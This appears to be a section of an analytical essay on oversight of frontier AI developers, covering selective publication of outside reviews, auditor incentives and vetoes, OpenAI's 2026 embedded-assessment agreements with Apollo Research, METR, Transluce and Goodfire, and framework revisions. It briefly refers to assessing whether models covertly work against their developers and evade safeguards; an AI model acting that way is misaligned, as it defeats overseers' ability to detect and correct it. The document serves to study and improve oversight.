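If a developer withholds an alarming result, outsiders may describe the model's capability as unknown, when it is unknown only to them. If a developer reads a threshold narrowly because the broad reading would be expensive, the dispute looks like a disagreement about what the words mean. OpenAI's reading of its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex could have been what the company always meant or what suited it in February 2026. The published wording can't show which, but a dated internal note from before the model existed could. An auditor that softens its findings to keep its access will seem to agree with the developer.

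Selective publication also affects what readers can infer from outside reviews. Suppose a review is reassuring 90% of the time if a model is safe and 30% of the time if it is dangerous. One reassuring review then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of safety. This holds even if the developer could have vetoed the review, because it would have published a reassuring one anyway. The veto matters when readers expect a review and it never appears, which should make them suspicious.

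The ratio falls if the developer quietly commissions four independent reviews and publishes one that is reassuring. The chance of getting at least one such review is almost 100% for a safe model and 76% for a dangerous one:

$$\frac{1-0.1^4}{1-0.7^4} \approx 1.3$$

If readers learned that the other three reviews were alarming, the ratio would be about 0.009, which is strong evidence of danger. Announcing every review before it starts would prevent alarming reviews from being left out without readers noticing.

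A veto can also do harm even if no one uses it. If the reviewer softened one in three alarming conclusions to avoid a veto, the ratio for a single review would fall from 3 to 1.75. Readers can't detect this softening by counting publications.

Critics and auditors have interests too. Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations all assess developers and could benefit if companies adopted the paper's proposals. An incentive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Applying a rule only when it serves one's interests is a better sign of bad faith than having an incentive.

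Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships, that companies use standard terms so they can't shop for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want companies to be able to correct factual errors in an audit without influencing its conclusions. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's February report, one of which allowed corrections, show that this is possible.

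### Who decides what the public sees

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's May 2026 review of that report but allowed METR to publish serious criticism. Outsiders still can't know whether METR would have written anything different if Anthropic had no veto.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements mainly concern whether models act against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice, rather than dangerous capabilities. A capability review would still need to settle the same terms.

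Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its conditions in detail, and thezvi quotes Apollo's.

| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Length | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
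| Redactions | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits on publication | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
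| What the assessor may disclose about the limits | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions affect the conclusions, and when OpenAI declined to confirm something |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce has editorial control of its report. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

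The last row of the table is the most useful for tracing disagreements. Readers have to take a claim on trust when its evidence is redacted, but if the assessor says the redacted evidence mattered, they at least know they are missing a fact. The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to work around. If Transluce found a serious problem in an internal model and none in the released ones, the committee would know about both findings, but the public would know only about the second.

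METR's agreement covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within that run, though OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

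In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the agreements break this promise, since OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security and choose which staff Apollo speaks to. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

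OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce, however, says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

The two sides therefore agree about much of what the assessors will see but disagree mainly about which promise to judge it by. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi thinks the agreements plausibly meet that commitment but clearly don't meet Altman's. He still welcomes them as a possible first step.

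Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit. But if a report covers only the repaired model, readers cannot check whether the developer's original verdict was right. The assessor should therefore also record what it found before the repair.

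### When commitments age and openness does harm

Anthropic had set a cut-off below which it could rule out that a model was equivalent to a junior researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored above it, which left the question open, so the company relied on its staff survey. Developers that fix their criteria in advance will often face this problem as models improve.

Developers can be more or less open about the limits of an outdated test. In its Claude Sonnet 3.7 report, Anthropic wrote that it considered one biology benchmark saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In its Claude 4 report, it noted that the models were below the threshold on the same benchmark but didn't repeat the warning. Anthropic may have had a reason, but someone who read only the second report would have found the result more reassuring than Anthropic had recently thought such results were.

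Frameworks change too, and forbidding revisions would keep bad thresholds in force. A developer can instead date each version, explain the change, and judge the next model under both the old and new wording. Critics can then see whether the new wording changed the verdict and, if it did, ask whether the reason for the revision was good. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for audits, which would state their assumptions and expire automatically if one of them stopped being true.

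Transcripts of a biology test can contain dangerous information about particular pathogens, and Charnock and colleagues warn that they can also reveal how testers got past a model's safeguards. Publishing the questions can also spoil a test, because later models may learn the answers in training. Developers can redact the most dangerous passages or show the full records only to evaluators with strong security. The public could still read the scoring rule, the number of attempts and the reason for the verdict, which rarely help an attacker. But anyone who doubts that the testers prompted the model well would have to rely on the few people who have seen the transcripts, and those people may need the developer's permission to say what they found.
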